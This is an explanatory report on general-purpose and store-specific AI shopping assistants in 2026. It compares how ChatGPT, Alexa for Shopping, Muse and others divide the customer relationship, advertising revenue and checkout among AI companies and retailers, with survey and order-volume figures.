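# General-purpose and store-specific AI shopping assistants: who controls the customer relationship, and why platforms block or admit outside agents

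## General-purpose and store-specific shopping assistants

An AI shopping assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, suggests and compares products, and sometimes places the order. Some are general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which can also draft a letter or explain a tax form. Others belong to one store, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. A shopper can make the same request to either kind, and the company that runs the assistant she chooses learns what she wants before its rivals do.

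Suppose a parent in the United States needs a pushchair for under $300 by Friday and starts with ChatGPT, where OpenAI launched a "shopping research" tool in November 2025. As Soper and Day reported in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* (2025), the tool first uses a short quiz to ask about details such as budget, colour and size. It then gathers information from the web and suggests ten to fifteen items, which the shopper marks "more like this" or "not interested". The pushchairs come from many shops. Delivery by Friday is hard to confirm because it depends on a shop's stock and her address, and OpenAI advised users to check details on the seller's own site. She follows a link and buys from a shop that she may never have used before. Since 13 November 2026, if she has a Pro subscription, she can instead have one of OpenAI's agents, which the company calls dots,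 pay for the pushchair once she has approved the purchase and passed a security check, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

Now suppose she opens Amazon's app instead and types the same words into the search bar. Alexa for Shopping searches a catalogue that Amazon controls, and Amazon already has her address, card and past orders. According to Amazon's launch announcement of May 2026, the assistant can also draw on what she has told it about her family, compare products and show how a price has changed over the past year. If the pushchair she likes costs $340, she can tell the assistant to buy it when the price falls to $300. But she sees only pushchairs that Amazon sells, hosts for other sellers or has chosen to link to, so she would miss a cheaper one at a baby shop outside those lists.

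### Three tests

Retail executives call general-purpose assistants "horizontal", because they work across many shops, and store-specific assistants "vertical". The two kinds differ in whose catalogue they search, whose customer records they use, and who runs and pays for them.

A horizontal assistant, or general-purpose assistant, searches the goods of many stores. It has no store's order history, only what the user has typed or connected to it. A company other than the seller owns it and funds it through subscriptions, advertising or fees from stores. A vertical assistant, or store-specific assistant, works from the catalogue and customer records of one store or platform. That store or platform runs it, or has a contractor run it, and recovers the cost through sales and advertising. Bain's brief *Agentic AI in Retail* reports that Amazon already serves sponsored ads in its assistant's chats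 and that OpenAI has tested ads in ChatGPT with retailers such as Target.

Soper and Day, reporting for Bloomberg, asked several assistants what to buy a mother for Christmas. ChatGPT suggested a bathrobe from Victoria's Secret, and Perplexity, a general-purpose assistant from a start-up of the same name, suggested a $20 wooden photo frame from Etsy. Sparky suggested a pink hooded robe with "Mama Bear" on it. Only Amazon's assistant, then called Rufus, asked about the mother's interests and the price range. On learning that she liked classic films, it suggested a DVD set of Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn. A few answers from one newsroom are not enough to rank the assistants, and all of them have changed since. But Rufus found the better gift by asking follow-up questions, which any assistant can do, with no obvious help from Amazon's customer records.

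### The terms of online retail

A retailer buys goods and resells them. A marketplace hosts other firms' goods and takes a percentage of each sale as commission. Amazon and Walmart do both; Etsy is mainly a marketplace. The merchant of record is the firm that legally makes the sale, takes the payment and is responsible for refunds and disputes. When ChatGPT links a shopper to a shop's website, the shop keeps that role.

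Stores also earn money from retail media, the ads they sell on their own pages, such as sponsored products in search results. A sponsored search result is worth paying for only if a person looks at the page. Bain estimates that roughly 65% of US and European retail media spending goes to ads on the stores' own sites. Soper and Day put Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at almost $70 billion.

An outside agent is an AI agent that acts for a shopper on a site whose owner does not run that agent. It can use either the store's website or a checkout protocol. A browser agent uses the website as a person would, by reading pages, clicking and typing. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* gives OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet as examples. A checkout protocol is a published standard that lets an agent and a store exchange product, basket, payment and order data directly.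 The two most important are the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 with the payments company Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify (a supplier of online-shop software), Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. A browser agent can try any public site, but an agent can use a protocol only with stores that have signed up to it.

### Who chooses the product

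How much of a purchase an assistant takes over does not depend on whether it is general-purpose or store-specific. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical study of pricing, separates assistance, in which the AI curates options and the consumer chooses, from delegation, in which the AI selects the product and the consumer approves the purchase. One service can do both. Among the paper's examples, the store-specific Rufus and the general-purpose ChatGPT shopping research count as assistance. Two others illustrate the move towards delegation: Alexa for Shopping, which can build baskets and make routine purchases automatically, and Muse, the general-purpose assistant that Meta released in September 2026, which can research products and buy them with the user's approval.

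Guo and colleagues define delegation by who selects the product. In ordinary use, the term also covers an AI that buys a product the shopper has chosen. With Amazon's Auto Buy, for example, the shopper names a product and a target price, and the assistant checks the price for up to six months. According to Amazon, when the price meets the target, the assistant places the order with the shopper's default card and address, then notifies the shopper, who has 24 hours to cancel free of charge. The shopper does not approve the order when it is placed. With ChatGPT Wallet, an agent may have done all the searching and narrowing, but the user must approve each payment.

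A store's own assistant is in one respect more autonomous than a general-purpose one, though people tend to use the word "agent" for the general-purpose kind. Amazon has an advantage because it already has the customer's card on file and handles cancellations itself. An outside company that bought the wrong pushchair would have to resolve the problem with the store that sold it.

### The assistants on offer in late 2026

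Several assistants changed names during 2026, which makes older reports confusing. Amazon launched Rufus in February 2024 and folded it into Alexa+, its general voice assistant, on 13 May 2026 under the name Alexa for Shopping. Rufus figures up to that date therefore describe the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) confirmed that US customers can use Alexa for Shopping without a paid Prime membership or an Amazon Echo device.

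OpenAI has changed its approach to shopping in ChatGPT since autumn 2025, when it launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy from some merchants without leaving the chat. It soon pulled back, and by March 2026 had redesigned how users find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In November, it brought payment back with Wallet. Instant Checkout relied on merchants that had signed up, whereas OpenAI designed Wallet to work with businesses' existing payment systems, provided that their sites allow the agent in.

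| Assistant | Run by | Kind | What it does for a shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Horizontal | Finds and compares products; its agents can pay, for US Pro subscribers |
| Gemini, and AI Mode in Google Search | Google | Horizontal | Shops with participating stores through the Universal Commerce Protocol |
| Muse | Meta | Horizontal | Researches and buys with approval; also handles email and calendars |
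| Perplexity, with the Comet browser | Perplexity | Horizontal | Recommends products; Comet can operate store websites |
| Claude | Anthropic | Horizontal | General assistant whose desktop version can operate websites |
| Alexa for Shopping (formerly Rufus) | Amazon | Vertical | Recommends, compares, reorders and buys at a set price |
| Sparky | Walmart | Vertical | Recommends products |
| Magic Apron | Home Depot | Vertical | Advises on home-improvement projects |
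| Penny | Priceline | Vertical | Compares flights, hotels and cars |
| Lu | Magalu (Brazil) | Vertical | Recommends products and takes payment inside WhatsApp |

### Cases that split the tests

Most of the products in the table give the same answer on all three tests. Some arrangements do not, and they are multiplying.

**A store's assistant inside ChatGPT.** On 10 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Business Hub", where companies manage their listings, and Business Agents, which answer questions about one company's goods inside ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that Business Agents are open at first only to eligible US e-commerce and online-service firms. Each agent is vertical by catalogue, because it covers one company's goods. The test of who runs it gives a mixed answer, because the company supplies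 the facts but OpenAI owns the app, the user's account and the screen on which the answer appears. The result of the records test depends on whether the shopper also signs in to the store. Walmart's Sparky raises the same difficulty when it operates inside other companies' assistants, as Magalu's Lu has long done in WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. All of these assistants are vertical by catalogue, but they operate inside another company's app.

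On 2 September 2026 Anthropic released stand-alone code and instructions for retailers building agents on Claude, described in its *Building commerce agents with Claude*. The package contains two working examples, a shopping agent and a merchant agent. The shopping agent runs in the retailer's own app or website and connects to its catalogue, basket, checkout, customer preferences and order history. Asked for a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove for a weekend with two children, it searches the catalogue, puts together a compatible set and passes the basket to the checkout. It also handles deliveries, returns and refunds. Guardrails limit it to the products and prices in the catalogue, and Anthropic says it avoids manipulative upselling. The retailer handles payment. The merchant agent works for the store's staff. It reports on sales, flags stock that is about to run out and proposes discounts,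 and a person approves any change before it goes live.

On all three tests the shopping agent is vertical, because the retailer provides its catalogue, records and budget. The retailer operates the assistant, and Anthropic supplies the model. Supplying a model doesn't make a company the operator. Amazon's own page on Rufus lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the underlying models, together with Amazon's Nova and a custom model, but Rufus is still an Amazon product.

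The supplier still has some hold over the retailer. InternetRetailing's *Anthropic's retail AI push raises new questions over customer ownership* (2026) warned that retailers using the tools could miss out on data about what customers want, and that they would depend on an outside company for technology, pricing and future direction. Retailers would indeed be dependent, but the loss of data is less clear, because the conversation takes place on the retailer's site and the code connects to the retailer's own systems. Whether retailers lose data will depend on their contracts. Anthropic also advertises that retailers with shopping agents on Claude have seen baskets up to 35% larger and shoppers 60% more likely to buy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* pointed out that these are the company's own figures. Anthropic does not name the retailers behind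 them, and shoppers who open a chat may already have decided to buy something.

**An Amazon assistant that buys from other shops.** Through a programme called Shop Direct, Amazon shows products that it does not sell, and for some of them its Buy for Me feature places the order on the other shop's site. Guo and colleagues put the programme at more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. The catalogue test gives a mixed result, because the goods belong to many stores, as they would in ChatGPT. The other two tests still point to a store-specific assistant, because Amazon runs it and the shopper's Amazon account supplies the address and the card. Bain classes such assistants separately, as "off-site retailer agents". They are better seen as vertical assistants with a larger catalogue, because Amazon still decides how far the catalogue extends and has a stake in which sale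 goes through. In Guo and colleagues' model, the platform earns a commission on the products it hosts and nothing on the rest.

Google's Gemini counts here as a general-purpose, or horizontal, assistant because the goods and the sale belong to other firms. That alone does not make it neutral, because Google also earns money from sellers who want better placement. It runs a shopping service that gathers product listings from merchants, and it sells advertising beside them. Bain reports sponsored products in the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Google holds a great deal of information about its users, but no store's full order history.

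Amazon is approaching the same middle ground from the other side. Alexa for Shopping and Alexa+ now share conversations with each other. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer types a dishwasher's error code into the shopping app and gets advice for the right make, because she had discussed detergent for that machine with the Echo in her kitchen. No shop would have had this kind of customer record ten years ago. A store that also runs a general assistant can collect information about what people discuss at home as well as what they buy.

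Some shoppers run their own agents. Mastercard's playbook describes open-source programs such as OpenClaw, which work on the user's device and navigate merchants' sites on their own. Because the shopper runs the assistant, neither a store nor an AI company can steer it through the app, though a company usually still supplies the model.

### The case for each kind

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made the fullest case for vertical assistants. On an earnings call in February 2026, he named four things shoppers want: broad selection, low prices, fast delivery and a retailer they trust to look after them. CX Dive quoted him as calling horizontal agents "pretty good at aggregating selection" but saying that retailers do far better on all four together. He added that horizontal agents have none of a customer's shopping history and get many product details and prices wrong. He predicted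 that "a lot of customers" would end up with a good shopping agent from the retailer itself (Retail Brew, *Amazon CEO says shoppers will choose retailers over third-party AI platforms*, 2026). On the late October call he went further, saying he expects Alexa for Shopping to be the "primary shopping agent" for Amazon's customers, though the company also anticipates working with horizontal agents (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026).

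Much of this argument supports Amazon's store and has little bearing on its assistant. Low prices, fast delivery and good treatment after the sale come with an Amazon order whoever places it. Order history and the accuracy of prices and product details do affect the choice of assistant, and both depend partly on what stores allow. Soper and Day noted that retailers have long guarded purchase histories and reviews, and that their websites were never designed to hand purchasing over to third parties. A general-purpose assistant with a live feed of Amazon's prices would make fewer of the mistakes that Jassy complains of. He partly concedes this when he speaks of finding a better experience "together", on terms that suit both sides.

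The opposing argument is that shoppers want one assistant that compares every store, because no store has much reason to send them to a cheaper rival. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting supports this with a survey of 4,250 consumers in Britain, the United States, France and Germany. According to InternetRetailing, 74% preferred an independent assistant for shopping and only 10% wanted AI inside a single retail or delivery platform. The margin is wide, but the survey measured stated preferences, and if the questionnaire used the word "independent", it made that option sound better. Bain reports that shoppers trust retailers' own agents three times as much as third-party ones to complete a transaction. Both findings can be right, because people may want a neutral adviser for the search and a familiar shop for the payment. Jones himself expects shoppers to build a shortlist in one place and buy in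 another. He also points out that most small shops could not afford to build a good assistant, so a general-purpose one may be the only kind that ever recommends their goods.

Jassy's prediction is difficult to check at Amazon, which blocked Muse from its store in September 2026. Customers there cannot choose between Muse and Alexa for Shopping, so heavy use of Alexa for Shopping is little evidence that they prefer it. Walmart is a better test because its customers can use either the store's own assistant, Sparky, or Muse, which Walmart has welcomed (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

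## What a customer relationship consists of

Retailers who worry about assistants often talk about "owning the customer". In Chain Drug Review's *AI adopters face ‘sovereignty trade-off’*, the consultant Tom Sebok warned stores against becoming "a back-end fulfillment center for somebody else's AI solution". Kartik Hosanagar, a marketing professor at Wharton, described a similar outcome to Retail Dive (2026), in which the shopper researches and buys on OpenAI's site and Walmart ships the order. Both men treat the customer relationship as a single thing that one firm loses and another gains.

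A customer relationship has seven parts, and different firms can hold each of them. A parent who needs a pushchair, for example, states her need, signs in to an account, leaves a record of pages viewed and goods bought, sees products in some order, pays, takes delivery or returns the item, and later hears from the store again or goes back to it. Some of these parts are worth far more to a store than others.

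### What each part is worth to a store

The stated need is what the customer types, such as "pushchair under $300 by Friday". On its own site, a store can record the search, the products she clicks and how long she looks at each. Searches that end without a purchase are especially useful because the store's buyers can use them to decide what to stock. If forty people a week search a baby shop's site for a pushchair that fits in an aircraft's overhead locker and then leave, the shop can order one, but it may never learn of the demand if they ask ChatGPT instead. Nikki Baird of Aptos, a retail technology firm, told Retail Dive that a retailer loses this context unless the AI company shares everything that led up to the purchase.

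Account identity means a name, an address, a login and usually a saved card. It lets a store recognise a returning customer and match a return to an order. Amazon lacked it for some orders in November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' purchases through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) argued that customers risked having trouble returning goods bought this way. That is one side's account of a dispute, but the difficulty is easy to see, because Amazon's order records showed Perplexity as the buyer.

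A store has a record of every order it fills, whoever sent it, but it has a customer's browsing history only from its own site. Stores use both to recommend goods. Amazon also uses them to attract advertisers, since a maker of car seats will pay more to reach someone who bought a pushchair last month than to reach the average shopper. EMARKETER calls customer data a major selling point of Amazon's advertising business and warns that purchases routed through agents could limit Amazon's access to it.

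The customer relationship also includes control over how products are ranked. Kaba lists reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and the customer's own history as factors that shape the Amazon shopping experience. A store that controls the page can also put a pushchair with a better margin near the top, or a rain cover beside it. The consultancy AlixPartners (2026) says retailers lose some chances to upsell or prompt impulse purchases when agents do the shopping. A store can also sell places in the ranking to advertisers.

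Taking payment brings a shop revenue and lets it see which visits led to sales. Elissa Brown of AppsFlyer says in *Retailers Reassess AI Commerce to Regain Control of the Customer Journey* (Roche, 2026), "If you can't see conversion, you can't learn." For example, a shop that changes its pushchair photographs needs to know whether more people then buy one.

Delivery and returns mostly cost a store money, so the gain comes from reducing those costs. For example, a customer with a parcel due on Thursday can add a pack of nappies to it, so that Amazon ships one box instead of two. Kaba complained that Perplexity's Comet browser did not offer customers that option. Stores also learn from returns which products disappoint customers.

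A shop that can contact a customer directly saves the cost of finding her again. If it has the parent's email address and a record of the pushchair, it can write to her about a car seat nine months later for almost nothing. A shop without that information has to pay Google or Meta to reach her. Amazon depends on such advertising less than most shops. In July 2025 it stopped advertising on Google Shopping in the United States, according to AlixPartners. Jassy has said that search engines supply a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic, and outside agents a very small part of that, CX Dive reported.

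### How a sponsored listing makes money

When the parent searches Amazon for "lightweight pushchair", Amazon immediately auctions sponsored listings among the sellers who want to appear for those words. The results page mixes unpaid, or "organic", results with paid ones labelled "Sponsored", and the same pushchair can appear as both, according to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), an economic study of how sellers set prices and ad bids. Amazon calls these paid listings Sponsored Products, and they account for about 78% of what sellers spend on Amazon advertising.

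A bid is the price a seller will pay for one click. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products for books* gives the example of two authors bidding $0.75 and $0.60 on the words "war novels". The higher bid wins, but relevance to the search also counts, so a high bid alone would not place an unrelated product among the novels. According to Amazon Ads' *How does bidding work for Sponsored Products?*, the seller pays only when a shopper clicks.

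Amazon earns advertising income even when shoppers browse without buying. As a hypothetical example, if a click on a pushchair listing costs the seller $0.75 and one click in twenty ends in a sale, the seller spends $15 on advertising for each pushchair sold, on top of Amazon's commission. Amazon earns $14.25 of that from the nineteen clicks that led to no sale.

A browser agent loads the same page, ads included, but no person sees the ads. In its November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon argued that its advertisers pay for ads shown to humans, so it has to find and remove the impressions (single showings of an ad) that agents generate before billing, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Google similarly classes clicks and impressions from bots as invalid and does not charge for those it detects before billing, according to its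 *About invalid traffic*.

Sellers might lose sales by paying to promote their products to AI shopping agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how agents chose among products and found that a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection, while an "Overall Pick" tag raised it a lot. The weight agents gave to price, ratings and reviews varied widely between models, and the models on sale now are newer, so the size of the "Sponsored" penalty may have changed.

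Advertising still works on shoppers who use an assistant, as long as they read the screen themselves. The owners of general-purpose assistants sell ad space in them, as Amazon does in its own assistant. According to the platform documentation reviewed in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI may show ads below ChatGPT's answers to eligible users on its Free and Go plans, and Google fills the ad slots around its AI search summaries from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. The company that ranks the products receives the ad income, and a pushchair maker can move its budget from Amazon to OpenAI if parents now start their shopping there.

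Amazon has a large advertising business at stake. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports advertising revenue of $68.6 billion for 2025, up 22% from $56.2 billion in 2024. The figure covers display and video advertising as well as sponsored listings, and was just under 10% of total sales of $716.9 billion. Amazon's two retail segments, North America and International, include the advertising and had a combined operating income of $34.4 billion. Amazon does not publish the profit on advertising alone, but if the ads cost less than half of their revenue to run, the rest of those two segments lost money overall.

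Amazon's advertising growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 11% from a year earlier to $19.64 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) linked the slowdown to Amazon moving its Prime Day sale to June, in the previous quarter, and reported that the company expected growth in the high teens for the fourth quarter. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that agents have started to reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, and Amazon in any case tries to keep them out of its store.

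### Who holds each part

How much of the customer relationship a store keeps depends on how the shopper reaches it. In the table, "store" means the shop that sells the pushchair from its own stock, and "assistant" means the company behind the general-purpose assistant or agent.

| Part | (a) Store's own site | (b) Click through from an assistant | (c) Payment inside the assistant | (d) Store's assistant inside another assistant | (e) Browser agent |
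|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Store | Assistant | Assistant | Both | Assistant |
| Account identity | Store | Store, once she signs in or pays | Assistant; store gets order details | Both | Store, if the agent uses her account |
| Browsing and purchase history | Store | Store, from the click onwards | Assistant has the chat, store the order | Store; assistant may have the chat | Store, but the agent did the browsing |
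| Ranking and presentation | Store | Assistant, then store | Assistant | Store, within its own range | Assistant, working from the store's pages |
| Payment | Store | Store | Store, on the assistant's screen | Store | Store |
| Delivery and returns | Store | Store | Store | Store | Store |
| Next contact | Store | Both | Mostly assistant | Both | Mostly assistant |

The entries for (c) are the least certain, because contracts decide how much an assistant's owner passes on beyond what the store needs to send the goods. Walmart has tried both (c) and (d). *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout from November 2025, and that shoppers who could pay in the chat bought about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's site. Walmart then put Sparky inside ChatGPT.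 Shoppers sign in with their Walmart accounts, their baskets match the ones on Walmart's site, and Walmart's own system completes the sale. Walmart thus regains control of the account, the basket and the ranking of its own goods, but not of when ChatGPT users turn to Sparky. Other retailers are also marketing products through AI while bringing the transactions and data back to their own sites, according to *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (PYMNTS, 2026).

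With a browser agent, much depends on where the shopper's login is stored. Meta's Muse runs on Meta's cloud and keeps her credentials there. Meta says the AI model itself cannot see them, while Amazon accuses the service of capturing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports both positions. Perplexity has said publicly that Comet stores credentials only on the user's own device. Either way, the order arrives under her name and the store can still email her. But her browsing history becomes less reliable, because if the agent opens sixty pushchair pages in a minute without identifying itself, the store records those visits as hers.

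### What the merchant of record keeps

The store handles payment and delivery in every column of the table. Companies have mostly designed payment tools for agents to work this way. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, sellers keep their own back-end systems and payment processing, according to *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026). OpenAI says that with ChatGPT Wallet, the agent pays without access to the user's actual card details, and the user keeps the card's rewards and dispute protections. The store charges the card, delivers the pushchair and handles any complaint if the pushchair is faulty.

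Being merchant of record doesn't get a shop chosen. If three shops sell the same pushchair at $289 and all are ready to take that role, ChatGPT's ranking decides which one a parent sees first. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said the factors it considered in ranking merchants with the same product included price, quality and whether the merchant had enabled the feature, Retail Dive reported. So a shop could improve its chances by letting OpenAI host the payment. OpenAI has since pulled back from Instant Checkout, but the episode shows that whoever controls the ranking can ask for other parts of the customer relationship in return for a better position.

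Conversely, Amazon has a strong hold on customers even when it is not the legal seller. When another firm sells through its marketplace, Amazon states that it is "not the seller of record". But the shopper searches on Amazon, sees results in an order Amazon sets, and buys through her Amazon account. Amazon collected $172.2 billion in commissions, shipping and other fees for services to such sellers in 2025. With its Buy for Me feature, another retailer even makes the sale on its own site and fulfils the order, while Amazon remains what AlixPartners calls the "customer-facing layer".

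In its list of competitors, Amazon's 10-K also groups virtual assistants with search engines and comparison-shopping sites as ways to discover and acquire goods. An assistant can compete with Amazon for a shopper's query without having a warehouse.

### Can an assistant take the whole relationship?

Sebok's warning fits some shops well. AlixPartners imagines someone telling ChatGPT that she has a dinner party on Saturday and asking what she needs. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, could take the order through its connection to ChatGPT before any supermarket came up. The consultancy thinks shops selling commodities are the most exposed, because customers who care only about price and speed have little reason to prefer one shop over another. But Sebok also mentions Domino's and McDonald's, which sell through delivery marketplaces they don't control and have also built strong ordering systems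 of their own. Whether a store can do the same depends on what else ties the shopper to it.

How much each company knows about a shopper depends partly on how many assistants she uses. Suppose she asks ChatGPT about pushchairs in August and Muse about car seats in December, and buys both from Target. OpenAI knows about the first and Meta about the second, while Target has both orders and so the fuller record of what she bought there. Using several competing services, which economists call multi-homing, also helps a store in a dispute with one assistant's owner, because the store can still reach her through another. People do seem ready to try a new assistant. Muse passed ChatGPT to take first place in Apple's App Store ranking ten days after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), though a download ranking cannot show how many people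 kept using both. Muse also handles email and calendars, and switching gets harder as an assistant learns more about someone's week. If most shoppers settle on one assistant, its owner will have a view of their purchases across all stores that no single store can match.

A paid membership is a stronger tie. Prime members pay in advance and get fast, free shipping on tens of millions of items. Once the parent has paid, a pushchair from Amazon costs her nothing extra to ship, while one from a rival may. An assistant that knew she was a member and compared total cost and delivery time would have to rank Amazon higher. Amazon took $49.6 billion in subscription fees in 2025, including fees for video, music and other subscriptions. Membership can also influence her choice of assistant. In its results for late 2025, Amazon (2026) said that Alexa+ was free for Prime members and cost $19.99 a month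 as a stand-alone subscription. Prime makes a member more likely to order from Amazon, but if she asks ChatGPT first, OpenAI learns what she wants before Amazon does.

Physical shops protect other parts of the customer relationship. A parent may want to fold and lift the pushchair and see whether it fits in her car boot, and she can return it over a counter. AlixPartners calls stores "powerful relationship assets" and thinks that trusted chains with both shops and websites may hold up better than sellers of similar goods without them. Alex Baldock, head of the British electronics chain Currys, argues that AI agents may amplify established retailers' strengths, such as trust and service, though he has an obvious interest in the idea. Amazon has less of this protection than its size suggests, since its physical stores sold $22.6 billion of goods in 2025, about a twelfth of what its online stores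 sold.

Even in a physical shop, customers can take their questions to an outside assistant. Baird compares today to the iPhone's arrival in 2007, when customers began to check reviews and rivals' prices in the aisle. Shoppers can now ask ChatGPT, which Baird likens to having a sales assistant who is an expert in every store. The parent might try three pushchairs, ask ChatGPT which one lasts longest, and pay at the till. The shop would have the sale, the payment and any return, but OpenAI would know why she chose that pushchair.

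## Which assistants shoppers use and how well they work

Bain surveyed 1,105 US shoppers in August 2026 about the holiday season. About 60% planned to start on a retailer's or brand's own site, up from 51% a year earlier, according to Practical Ecommerce's *The Race to Own AI Shopping* (2026). Among online buyers, 24% planned to start on an AI platform such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 17%. Bain advises retailers on AI and is a partner of Anthropic, so it benefits when AI shopping looks popular, though the larger figure is for retailers' and brands' own sites.

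Both shares rose. If each person named only one starting point, the share who meant to begin elsewhere, such as on a search engine or social media, halved from 32% to 16%. The 60% is poor evidence that people like stores' own assistants, because a parent who starts on Walmart's site may look for a pushchair with the search box and never open Sparky, Walmart's assistant.

Other estimates of the share of people who start with AI are close to Bain's. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) put it at one in five shoppers during Cyber Week, the week of Thanksgiving sales that ends on Cyber Monday. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, also found 20% in a survey of 501 Australians, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*.

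Estimates of how many people have ever shopped with AI vary much more. *Why AI Shopping Is Still Just a Smarter Search Bar* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in January 2026, 41% of consumers had used a dedicated AI platform to discover products. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for "at least one shopping task". Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said 72% had used an AI assistant as well as search engines to discover products. The survey questions were worded differently, so the differences between these figures don't measure growth.

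Amazon publishes large user totals for its own assistant. Rufus served 250 million shoppers in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and Constantin reported that Alexa for Shopping had reached 400 million users by late October 2026. But Amazon has built the assistant into its app's search bar, so the total may include people who only meant to search.

### A small share of visits

AI assistants send stores less than 1% of their web traffic, according to Bain's brief on agentic retail. Wahba reports that Bain reached the same figure in November 2026 using data from Similarweb, a web-measurement firm. For some retailers, AI also supplies up to a quarter of referral traffic, which includes only visits that begin with a link on another site. If AI supplied a quarter of a store's referral traffic but less than 1% of its total traffic, referrals would make up less than 4% of the store's visits.

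Growth rates look large because the base is small. EMARKETER found that AI-referred traffic to US retail sites rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. On Cyber Monday, 30 November, it was up 91% from a year earlier and 1,373% from two years earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). The Adobe figures imply that for every 100 AI visits on Cyber Monday 2024, there were about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026, a steady increase of roughly 700 a year.

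Adobe, which sells analytics and marketing software to retailers, counts an AI visit when a person clicks a link in a chat service or AI browser. A shopper who reads ChatGPT's advice and then opens Target's app would not appear in that count. Assistants therefore influence more purchases than the traffic figures show.

### Letting an agent pay

People are much more willing to ask an AI for advice than to let it spend their money. Only 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle a payment for them, according to a Harris Poll of 2,065 adults that Visa commissioned in May 2026 (Forestell, 2026, *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*). Trust rose to 61% when the question had Visa securing the transaction. Visa sells that security, so it benefits from a low first number and a high second one. The 23% is still consistent with other evidence. Around half of consumers told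 Bain they were not comfortable letting AI handle a whole purchase without them, and Walmart's customers bought far less often inside ChatGPT than on Walmart's own site.

On Black Friday 2026 (27 November), more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

Salesforce uses a far broader measure, counting sales that AI and agents influenced. For Cyber Week 2026, it forecast $75.8 billion of such sales, or 21% of the $357 billion it expected shoppers to spend online worldwide, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). For Black Friday 2025, it estimated $14.2 billion out of $79 billion, or 18%, according to Fortune (2025). These totals could include purchases where the shopper barely noticed a product recommendation, so they don't show how many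 sales depended on AI.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that agents placed. Forter sells fraud prevention to online merchants and advises them not to block shopping agents when they block other bots. On its network, agents placed 197 times as many orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Meta's Muse, which did not exist a year earlier, placed more than half of the 2026 agent orders.

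| Agent | Share of agents' orders, 23–29 November 2026 | Average order, September to November | How it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Store's web pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Store's web pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Store's web pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Store's web pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Universal Commerce Protocol |

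All six are outside agents, so these shares compare only general-purpose assistants and leave out Alexa for Shopping and Sparky. They also exclude any orders Muse might have placed at Amazon if Amazon had not blocked it in September. Browser agents' share of the orders rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November.

If Manic's ratio held on Forter's network, agents would have placed only about one order in a million there in 2025, and one in 6,150 after a 197-fold rise. Adobe put US online spending over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday at $48.6 billion, which is about 500 million orders at $98 each, Forter's average for direct purchases. One in 6,150 of those would be roughly 80,000 orders. Visa (2025) had predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Its forecast was not limited to five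 days or to the United States, but 80,000 orders is still far fewer.

The average agent order in Forter's data was $218, more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases. Part of the difference may come from what people ask agents to buy, since a few expensive flights can raise the average a great deal. Between September and November, travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119, and 72% of all agent orders were under $200.

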